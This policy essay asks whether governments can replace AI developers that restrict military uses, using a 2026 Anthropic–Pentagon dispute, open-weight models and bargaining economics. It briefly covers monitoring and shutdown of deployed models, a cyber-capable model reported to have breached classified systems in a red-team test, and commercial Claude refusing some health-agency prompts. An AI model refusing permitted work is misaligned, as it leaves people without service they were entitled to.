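# Open-Weight Models as Substitutes in Disputes Between Governments and Frontier AI Developers

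## What a government buys from an AI developer, and what it could use instead

Governments use large AI models for intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations and ordinary office work. Few build these models themselves, so they buy access from a handful of frontier developers, companies whose best model is among the most capable in the world at the time. The developers usually attach use restrictions, which are terms in a contract or usage policy that forbid certain uses. A dispute begins when a government wants to use a model in a forbidden way and the developer refuses to allow it.

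Suppose a defence ministry has spent a year building its intelligence reporting around one company's model. It now wants to run the model over its own citizens' phone, travel and purchase records, and the company refuses. The ministry can keep the model on the company's terms, use legal or commercial pressure to coerce the company, or switch to a substitute. How much it can get the company to concede depends heavily on what the substitute is and how much worse it is than the company's model.

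Most frontier models are closed, meaning customers can reach them only through the developer's own service or a licensed host, so the developer can set terms and withdraw access. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, though the licence may restrict use. This appeals to a ministry in a dispute with a developer because it doesn't need a company's permission to access the model. People disagree about whether such models are also good enough.

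### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

One such dispute broke out in the United States in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also uses the title Department of War) on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded terms that would let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. It refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth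 announced a supply-chain-risk designation, a procurement measure that excludes a supplier from defence systems and from contractors' defence work. Hours later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a deal to replace Claude in classified settings, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. The Pentagon issued its designation under two statutes, and Anthropic sued over both. The California court struck one designation down on 27 August. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, so the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems, as Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing in October, and in November the government urged the judges to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit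 Rehearing Bid*.

Nobody in the case contested the Pentagon's right to stop buying from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists the ordinary ways to do so: an agency can end a contract whenever that is in the government's interest, have a main contractor drop a subcontractor, or decline to award the next contract. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the solution was "to cancel the contract". The practical difficulty is finding a replacement for Claude, and the choice depends on what the Pentagon had been buying.

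### What comes with the weights

The weights are a very large file of numbers, and a ministry that held only the file could do little with it.

Someone has to run the model file on machines that may lawfully hold the ministry's data, and a rival with an equally good model may not have access to any. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a line of models for national-security customers, since March 2025, and gets it through partners' platforms. Scientific American describes Claude operating on classified networks inside the systems of Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. The choice of cloud also matters. When OpenAI signed its deal, its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

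Security accreditation takes longer. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude also received FedRAMP High and Impact Level 4 and 5 authorisations, the top grades of US cloud certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified data. The facility clearance belongs to the company, so a new supplier needs to obtain it only once and can then bring in later models under it. The cloud providers and the Pentagon still test every new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. Using an open-weight model does not require clearing the company that developed it, which removes one step, but someone in the government, or a contractor with its own clearance, then has to take responsibility for the model.

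The ministry also buys a version of the model that fits its work. Commercial Claude may decline to handle classified material, and Anthropic trains Claude Gov to accept it. In 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A customer that has downloaded a model has no supplier to fix such problems and must retrain the model itself.

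A government also buys the tools a model uses. A language model by itself produces text, but with access to search, files, code and other software it can carry out a task from beginning to end. The program that gives it those tools and executes its choices is called a harness. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute AI2, thinks the harness now matters so much that he worries far less about the weights. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a recorded conversation with Ball, he argued that even a huge open model, far better than any other, "almost doesn't matter" to people who cannot build the system around it.

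The last thing a government buys is the work of the developer's staff. OpenAI's arrangement keeps security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved in the classified deployment, according to ExecutiveGov. Anthropic had a smaller role, supplying the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and responding to feedback and requests.

### Who can refuse, and who can switch the model off

A developer can restrict the use of its model in three ways. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, run filters beside the model that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and have the customer agree to a usage policy. The filters did almost nothing on the Pentagon's systems, because Claude Gov's monitor recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see and had no ability to intervene. The usage policy was, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical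 means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

Anthropic also could not turn Claude off. Both sides ended up accepting that once a model is in place on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. So while Claude ran, Anthropic had about as little control over it as a developer has over a model someone else has downloaded. Anthropic did control the next model, because a deployed Claude is static and improving it means training a new model and replacing the old one entirely. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary of the appeals court ruling, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for the judges that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates.

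OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a quite different arrangement. It says the company's models run only in the cloud, alongside OpenAI's own safety software, over which it keeps "full discretion". OpenAI published this account of its own contract while under attack for signing it, so it may overstate the safeguards. If the account is accurate, the Pentagon left a supplier that could not interfere with a running model for one that can.

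A ministry outside the United States could also lose access to an American model because of a decision by the US government. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer. Users had lost Fable by about ten that evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the controls stayed in force until 30 June. Three months earlier, Ball had said in his conversation with Lambert that foreign officials already worried that an American president angry with Brazil, for example, might turn off the Brazilian public services that run on American closed models.

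### Four substitutes

A substitute here is whatever a government would use if it stopped using the developer's model, including no model at all.

| Substitute | Who can refuse a use | Who can switch it off | Who pays to run it | Who improves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival closed model | The rival, through contract, filters and training | The rival or its host, depending on whose machines it runs on; its home government can cut off foreigners | The host, which passes the cost on in the price | The rival |
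| Open-weight model | No company while it runs, though a licence may forbid some uses and training may leave refusals in the weights | Whoever owns the machines | The ministry | The publisher, if it releases another; otherwise the ministry |
| Government-built model | The government's own staff, courts and legislature | The government | The government, which also pays for the training | The government |
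| No model | The staff who do the work by hand | Nobody | The ministry, in wages and time | Nobody |

The rival closed model is the easiest substitute to adopt, but it changes the ministry's position least. The ministry would still depend on a supplier with its own views, so switching helps only if those views suit the ministry better.

With an open-weight model, the ministry takes over the running costs. Lambert's rough guess for a very large model was eighty nodes of Nvidia's H100 chips at $100,000 a day, plus the expertise to build a working system. That comes to about $36 million a year, or about a third of AI2's budget, which he puts at around $100 million. It is a small sum for the Pentagon, whose 2025 agreement with Anthropic alone was worth up to $200 million over two years, so hardware costs are unlikely to rule out an open model for a rich defence ministry. The last column of the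 table is more worrying, because a downloaded model does not improve after the download. Claude Gov was static too, but Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to deliver a successor. The publisher of an open model makes little money from it and may stop releasing new ones. Ball thinks the open ecosystem cannot rest on companies releasing models "out of the goodness of their hearts", and neither he nor Lambert claimed to know who would pay instead. The open models Ball compares with the American frontier are Chinese, which is a further complication for a Western defence ministry.

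If a government built its own model, no outside company could refuse to let it use the model. This is also the most expensive option, because the state has to pay for training as well as use and has to find people who can do it. Lambert pointed to state-backed efforts in the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland and expected more of them, but he did not think they affected the frontier. He also doubted that the US government could match Claude through a Manhattan Project-style effort.

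A government can also use no model at all, which is how all of this work was done until very recently. US defence and intelligence agencies only began using Claude in 2024. Some offices can manage without a model, at least for a few weeks. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal civil service, blocked Claude with immediate effect. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to find out which of their work depended on Claude and what might replace it, so presumably it had no existing list. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude.

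### Four terms from bargaining

An outside option is the best result a party can get if a negotiation fails. A tenant with a second flat lined up, for example, can push harder on the rent. The ministry's outside option is the best of the four alternatives in the table above, after accounting for the difficulty of switching. The developer's is to keep selling to its other customers. Harris and Cho compare the $200 million agreement with Anthropic's run-rate revenue (a year's revenue projected from current sales), which the company put at $14 billion in February 2026 and above $47 billion in May. Spread over two years, the agreement was worth less than one per cent of the February figure annually, so Anthropic could afford to lose the revenue from the contract itself.

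The switching cost is the one-off cost of moving to a substitute, in money, time, retraining and lost service. Someone changing banks, for example, has to redirect their bills whether or not the new bank is better. A buyer can incur part of this cost in advance by keeping several suppliers in use. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude, because no part of its work depended on a single vendor's language model.

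A capability gap is the difference in performance between the developer's model and the best available substitute at a given time. Its size depends on the task. Ball suspects that a very large fraction of AI use amounts to "glorified Google search", where a better model adds little, but in coding he finds the American closed models far ahead of the Chinese open ones. The ministry incurs the switching cost once, but it has to work with a weaker model for as long as the gap lasts.

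A threat is credible if the party making it would be better off carrying it out than dropping it once the other side has refused. The ministry's threat to leave is credible if using the substitute would still be better than giving in, after accounting for the switching cost and the gap between the substitute and the developer's model.

On 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Anthropic, which concedes some gap between Claude and its substitutes, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. He then threatened either to shut Anthropic out as a supply-chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objected in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department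 of War* that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential. They also imply different things about the substitutes, because a government content with its other vendors has little reason to commandeer a model. Hegseth may have been bluffing with one of the threats, or the Pentagon may not yet have known how good its alternatives were.

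## The case that a defiant developer can be replaced

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since said that the Pentagon had nothing ready to replace Claude in early 2026. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Venezuela that January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Anthropic calls the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a sign that it might lose access. Michael told a podcast in March that he had gone to Hegseth, worried about an outage or a refusal during the next operation (Fortune, 2026). He said the leadership then saw that it was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

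Michael regards this as a purchasing mistake that the Pentagon can correct by buying from several developers. If he is right, a developer that refuses a government's terms has leverage only until the government installs another developer's model.

### Several suppliers instead of one

Michael told a Washington conference in May that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor", according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). He said he couldn't simply turn on a few other models because connecting software to classified systems takes a lot of work. The Pentagon had already announced agreements on 1 May with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their AI products on its classified networks. It wanted an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", according to the press release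 quoted in Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks*. Rand Waldron, a vice president in Oracle's government cloud business, said the Pentagon wanted "to replace Anthropic with four model providers".

Michael gave his fullest argument to Vincent and other reporters in September (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the industry changes every month, "maybe every week," and the model's developer might have fallen behind.

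A developer's bargaining power over a customer comes largely from being better than the alternatives. If a different developer takes the lead every few months, the one that refuses today may no longer be the best by the time its contract ends. A department with four models already installed can then move its work to the new leader without repeating accreditation.

Models also have different strengths, so the best model overall may not be the best for a given office. Breaking Defense reported that in March Michael rated Claude "particularly" good at coding and xAI's model good with real-time content. By September he was saying that military users of Palantir's Maven system liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. But Michael had a decision to defend, and user preferences are weaker evidence than a performance test.

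James Marks, a retired major general who commanded the Army Intelligence Center, is more concerned with control than with performance. In *there’s a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, Marks (2026) writes that "no military commander would accept single point-of-failure dependence" in a weapon system or a communications network, meaning dependence on a part whose breakdown stops everything else. He thinks a closed model creates this dependence because its provider can rewrite its policies or "restrict access overnight without warning". In his view, open-weight models give armed forces "genuine operational control" because the forces can inspect and adapt the models and keep using them whatever the publisher later decides.

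Marks's warning fits a cloud service better than the Pentagon's copy of Claude, which Anthropic had no means of shutting down. The US government also gave the order that led to Fable 5's disappearance in June. But Marks has identified a problem that buying from several closed developers doesn't fix. Four companies could all adopt the same restriction, leaving a department that had contracts with all four without a supplier free of it. A model the department had already downloaded would still run. Michael seems to accept some of this. He called open-source models an important new direction for the Pentagon in a CNBC interview in May, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*.

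The strongest version of the view combines the two men's advice. A government would keep several closed models in case one developer refuses or falls behind, and an open-weight model in case they all refuse.

### Why a social network is harder to leave

Some of the large technology companies that have successfully defied governments ran social networks, which are generally harder for users to leave than AI models. Those companies' success therefore may not show that an AI developer could do the same.

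A product has a network effect when each user gets more out of it as others join. The standard example is the telephone, which is useless to its only owner. The economists Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, wrote the most that a customer would pay for such a product as

r + v(y)

where r is what the product is worth to the customer by itself, y is the number of people the customer expects to find on the network, and v(y) is the value that their presence adds. Each newcomer adds something, but less than the one before.

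Suppose a woman has 400 friends and relatives on a free social network. With nobody else there, it would be worth $5 a month to her as a place to keep photographs, and y contacts add 3√y dollars a month. Her 400 contacts add $60, for a total of $65. A rival then opens, also free, with better photo storage worth $8 a month to her. If she moves alone, she gets only that $8 and loses 88 per cent of the value she had. If everyone she knows moves with her, she gets $68. Each of her friends faces the same choice, so they could all gain by moving together, but none of them wants to go first.

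Suppose an AI model does work worth $10 million a month for a government department. The best substitute costs the same and would do work worth $9 million a month, and switching has a one-time cost of $6 million. Here v(y) is zero, because the department's reports get no better when the agriculture ministry uses the same model.

| | Stays | Moves alone | Moves with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
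| Social network user | $65 a month | $8 a month | $68 a month |
| Department | $10 million a month | $9 million a month, less $6 million once | $9 million a month, less $6 million once |

The department loses $18 million out of $120 million in the first year, and $12 million in each later year until the substitute catches up. If the substitute were much worse, the department would lose far more and might well stay. But its loss doesn't depend on whether anyone else moves, so it can decide by itself.

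Farrell and Klemperer (2006) make the same distinction in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics of being stuck with a supplier. Switching costs arise when a buyer wants its own purchases to work together over time, and network effects arise when a buyer wants to be compatible with other people. When users join a network one after another, the early ones constrain the later ones, which creates what Farrell and Klemperer call "collective switching costs". No single user can overcome these alone. A government department can bear its own switching costs, and its minister can order all the staff to move on a given date, whereas nobody can order all of Facebook's users to do so.

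AI models do have some network effects. Katz and Shapiro also describe an indirect kind, in which programmers write more software for a computer as more people buy it. A popular model similarly attracts tools and contractors, and a department whose contractors have all built around Claude will find Claude harder to leave. How much harder depends on compatibility, since tools that accept any model are as useful after the switch as before.

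Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while small firms tend to favour it. By that reasoning, a leading developer has some interest in tools that work only with its own model, while its rivals would prefer tools that also work with theirs. The Pentagon is a large enough customer to press for compatibility. According to Waldron, its officials have been asking cloud companies to make their systems connect with one another so that no vendor can lock the Pentagon in.

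### Meta and Canadian news

In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which requires the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news organisations. Google agreed to pay $100 million a year. Meta refused to pay, and on 9 August it removed news from Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada. It kept the block in place after Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, asked it to relent because people needed information during wildfires.

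The ban hurt publishers badly but hardly affected Meta. *When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked the Facebook pages of 987 Canadian news outlets from June to December 2023. National outlets lost about 64 per cent of their engagement (reactions, comments and shares) and local ones about 85 per cent. Almost half of the local outlets stopped posting on Facebook. Posts and reactions held steady in 589 Facebook groups devoted to politics or local affairs, where members had started posting screenshots of articles instead of links.

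Publishers could easily post on other platforms, and many already did, but their Facebook audiences did not follow. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) found that after a year, Canadian outlets had 43 per cent less engagement across all the main social platforms. They had gained about 600,000 interactions a month on TikTok, YouTube and X combined, but were still down by 8.2 million a month overall. Canadian politicians also kept using Facebook and Instagram to reach voters.

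The case is an imperfect test of network effects, however, because only 22 per cent of Canadians knew about the ban, so most users hadn't noticed a reason to leave Facebook. Meta could also hold out because it lost so little by dropping news. Anthropic was in a similar position, since the Pentagon's business was worth less than one per cent of its revenue. But rivals were offering replacements for the model Anthropic could withhold, whereas Meta could cut publishers off from millions of readers who weren't going to move.

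More than three years later, the ban is still in force, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a post on MediaPolicy.ca, a blog sharply critical of Meta. The government has softened its position, but Meta still said it would not pay. Early in 2026, a spokeswoman for Marc Miller, the responsible minister, told reporters "We want news back", and Miller said Canada could be "flexible" about the Act, according to Western Standard's *Federal government in discussions with Meta over return of news content*.

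In November Politico, citing an unnamed official, reported that Meta and the Canadian government had been close to a deal before Canada's trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Meta would have restored news, sought commercial agreements with publishers and funded two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money, in return for an exemption from the Online News Act. Miller will not discuss the talks, according to Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*, and Paul Deegan of the publishers' association News Media Canada thinks the deal is only a rumour. Rachel Curran, Meta's policy director in Canada, said the matter would "very likely" be resolved through the trade talks. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, read her remarks as a pressure tactic.

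Curran's mention of trade suggests that Meta also drew strength from American government support. Washington calls the Online News Act a trade irritant, so Meta has had its backing against a smaller country, whereas Anthropic's dispute was with Washington itself. Network effects therefore explain only part of Canada's retreat. Farrell and Klemperer remark that lock-in is "seldom absolute", and Meta's hold on publishers may be loosening after three years, since MediaPolicy.ca finds that many of them have adjusted to YouTube and TikTok.

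### The lock-in that AI products create

The main objection to the replaceability view is that AI products create their own obstacles to switching. After a year of use, an office has built custom agents (models set up to do a particular job with particular tools), stored notes and preferences, put its data into formats the system can read, and taught its staff how the model behaves. All of that may be worth less with another model.

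Some of it transfers poorly. An agent's memory usually sits outside the model, in files or a database, but a new model has to work from notes the old one wrote, and earlier experiments found that naive transfer between agents can make them perform worse. Migration is "not always a simple copy operation", according to *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), and rebuilding the memory may be impossible if nobody kept the original records. People also tune prompts, the written instructions they give a model, to one particular model. A replacement that performs poorly on the old prompts may only need new ones, but finding out takes work.

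*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that as people spend years with one AI, leaving will mean "re-teaching preferences, and accepting a blank slate", and that leading firms will gain market share as a result. A right to take their data elsewhere would weaken the effect. The prediction is theoretical and concerns consumers, some of whom have confided in their assistants. A procurement office has less personal history to lose by switching.

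Investors also seem to think that developers have protections beyond their weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared how different developers' market prices moved over the next two days. Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, fell by 35 and 17 per cent. Futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 2 and 5 per cent.

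Taboga's explanation is that customers buy a whole service, including distribution, computing capacity and contracts they trust, and that the large American companies have these things while the smaller Chinese ones don't. He warns that the futures trade thinly and that other news moved prices that week. But Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, which fits his explanation. The pause would not have affected a ministry running its own copy, though the ministry would have needed enough machines of its own.

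A US official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes there gets as much done as four hours on the government's own systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform rather than its models, because the platform would not let staff build agents, connect other software to the models or use them inside their email. This supports Lambert's view that the harness matters more than the weights. It also means the Pentagon could fix much of the problem without Anthropic.

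Those who think the developer is replaceable can accept nearly all of this. Stored context, custom agents and trained staff create switching costs in Farrell and Klemperer's sense, and one buyer can pay them without persuading anyone else to switch. These costs may be large, but the department can estimate them, budget for them and reduce them in advance by keeping its own records and insisting on tools that accept any model.

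Customers also do some of this work when they stay with a developer. Developers retire old models, and companies that reach a proprietary model through a cloud host have had to move to a new one roughly every 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026). Each time, they must choose a successor, adapt their prompts and test every product built on the old model. Leaving a developer therefore adds only the extra work of moving to a rival's model instead of the developer's next one. That extra work may be small for a software company, but for a defence ministry it includes getting security clearance for the new supplier, which took 18 months for Anthropic. Even so, Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had already moved.

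Switching costs still give the supplier power over a buyer who hasn't prepared. Farrell and Klemperer describe a common pattern, "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, in which a seller offers good terms to win a customer and worse ones once the customer is stuck. It happens because the first contract often leaves later purchases to be negotiated. The same could happen with use restrictions. A department that agrees terms only for the current model will have to negotiate over the next one when its staff already depend on the supplier. It would do better to settle the terms for later models in the first contract, while it can still easily choose another supplier.

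### How often commercial buyers switch

Businesses have had more chances to change models than governments have. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers models from many developers, and found that apps commonly used more than one model at the same time. New models gained customers quickly, and their use stabilized within weeks. Some releases took business from competing models, while others mostly brought in new demand.

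OpenRouter probably makes switching look easier than it is, because it attracts customers who want to choose between models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured requests to hosted open-weight models, reports that customers keep using old versions after new ones appear, even though switching should be easy. This is probably because they have already built around the old version, although a single snapshot cannot show how fast they eventually move. On a larger scale, Taboga reports that use of open-weight and Chinese models rose sharply in the eighteen months after the release of DeepSeek R1, a cheap Chinese open-weight model, in January 2025. Use of closed models also kept growing, so buyers as a group were adding models more than replacing them.

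A customer may also use several models without being able to replace one with another. Fradkin interprets his results as a sign that models differ enough for developers to keep some pricing power. An app that uses one model for coding and another for summaries may depend on each for its task. The Pentagon could end up in the same position with its four suppliers. Waldron expects it to use different models for code generation, data analytics, supply-chain management and targeting. If only one of them can do the targeting work well and its developer refuses, the other three suppliers can't provide an adequate replacement.

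## The case that a large enough lead cannot be replaced

In April 2026, less than two months after Hegseth announced that he was shutting Anthropic out, the company introduced a model that seemed too far ahead to replace. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems, and federal agencies soon asked the White House whether they could use it.

A government that bans a slightly better model loses a little quality, which it can tolerate. If it bans a model that does something no other model can, it loses that capability entirely, so it has a strong reason to make an exception. The developer can then refuse the uses it objects to and keep selling the model for others. On this view, a developer needs to lead in only one task, as long as that task matters to someone powerful.

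Some officials who disliked Anthropic still thought its models were the best. At the height of the dispute, a defence official said the talks were continuing only because "these guys are that good", according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

### What Mythos could do

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists when someone first exploits it. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and could help people without expertise mount sophisticated attacks. The company decided that a general release would be too dangerous. Instead, it gave the model to about 40 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could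 look for weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic later said that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

These are the seller's own figures. One administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and told Axios that the company was using Mythos to find friends in the government, and that this was working.

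A small gap between models can matter more in finding software flaws than in writing reports. Suppose a defence network runs software with 100 flaws. The leading model finds 80 of them, and the best substitute finds 60 of those 80. If a ministry relies on the substitute, an enemy with a model as good as the leader can find the 20 flaws it missed, and may need only one. A ministry that used the leading model would already have found those 20.

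The ministry loses nothing in defence by using the substitute while the enemy's model is no better, but that model will improve, and the ministry wants to repair the other 20 flaws before it does. American experts think China is perhaps six months behind, or less, according to Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar*, a Spanish version of an August New York Times article. The lead also helps in attack, because the enemy's networks may have the same 20 flaws.

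### What officials have said openly

The National Security Agency (NSA) had the most obvious use for Mythos of any agency. It intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose leadership had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The clearest public statement about the NSA's use of Mythos came from Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In June he said the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. The official said the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack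 a system to find its weaknesses.

The correction makes the story less alarming but supports the claim that the government was using Mythos. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the official accepted that the model had found flaws in classified systems.

Michael was more guarded, saying in May that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its particular ability to find and patch flaws, according to an article reposted by Freedom Bunker (2026). Stocktwits reported that he also said the NSA and the Commerce Department were evaluating all frontier models, including Chinese ones. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme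 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

The Pentagon can therefore describe its interest in Mythos as testing, which doesn't mean depending on the model. The NSA evaluates Chinese models, and nobody supposes that it relies on them. Even so, as far as these accounts show, Michael did not describe any other company's model as a separate national security matter in that interview, and he was defending a ban on Mythos's developer.

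### What rests on unnamed sources

The reports of heavier use come from anonymous sources. On 19 April two sources said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and one said its use was spreading within the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

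The Financial Times later reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, adapting Mythos to its needs. One person close to the arrangement thought the model would help the agency get into networks in countries such as China and Iran. According to TechSpot's summary, it was unclear whether the engineers were helping with live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

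By August the New York Times had reported that the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. The agency was testing American military networks and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A senior official who had recently left the government compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

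These reports and Warner's statement make it very likely that the NSA used Mythos on its own side's networks. The evidence that it used the model to attack foreign networks is weaker. The sources may also have exaggerated how much the agency needed Mythos, since officials who want to keep a tool have a reason to call it indispensable.

Civilian agencies were interested too. One administration official told Axios that every agency "except War wants to" use Anthropic, and cited the Department of Energy, which worries about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, emailed agencies to say it was looking into whether they could use Mythos. On 17 April Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and both sides called the meeting productive.

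Anthropic was also deciding who got the model. In April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, did not have it, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Turmoil inside the agency may partly explain this. Still, Anthropic had more would-be government customers than it was supplying, even though the president had told every agency to drop the company.

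### How much the lead accounts for

If a New York Times report from the spring is right, the NSA episode went further than an exception to the ban. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, Wiles personally approved supplying Anthropic's models to the agency. The two sides were finishing a contract that would bar the model from processing Americans' data and leave out the phrase "any lawful use". The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for agreements with other companies.

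In February the Pentagon insisted on being allowed all lawful uses and refused a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Under this contract, an agency inside the Pentagon would accept a similar limit from the same company a few months later. This is the best evidence that a lead can help a developer get the terms it wants, though the contract is a draft and the account of it comes from unnamed sources.

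Some of Anthropic's advantage may have come from the hardware the NSA happened to own. According to the same report, current models from OpenAI and other developers need Nvidia's new Grace Blackwell chips, which the intelligence agencies were short of. Mythos runs on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term solution for the NSA's classified networks. The White House has approved $9 billion for new chips, and if Congress agrees to the spending, this part of Anthropic's advantage will disappear even if no rival improves its model.

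The government also showed that it could do without the newest version, at least briefly. When the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 in June, parts of the NSA lost access to it, two people told Defense One. One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The officials who imposed the controls may have thought the NSA could spare the model for a while, or they may not have considered the NSA at all.

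It also matters that Anthropic was willing to sell what the NSA wanted. Neither of its two restrictions covered searching software for flaws or breaking into a foreign government's network. Mythos gave agencies a reason to keep buying what Anthropic permitted, but getting the Pentagon to give up what Anthropic forbade is harder. QOSHE's *Pentagon CTO rules out resolution with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Michael ruled out any reconciliation in early May, when Mythos was already in use. In November he still called the company a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for war or supply-chain activities, or for "those things that they refuse to do".

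The Pentagon found replacements for most of its work, and by September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work elsewhere. An unnamed Pentagon official told the New York Times that the military had kept access to the most advanced AI systems despite the ban, and had recently installed a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial launch. Both views therefore seem right about different tasks. The Pentagon could replace Claude as a general assistant, but for several months the NSA apparently could not replace Mythos.

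### What Anthropic could do without the Pentagon

A developer whose model has no equal may still give up its restrictions if it needs the contract to pay its staff. Anthropic didn't need the money. It had revenue of $16.3 billion and adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Revenue averaged about $90 million a day, so the $200 million Pentagon agreement was worth at most a little over two days' revenue.

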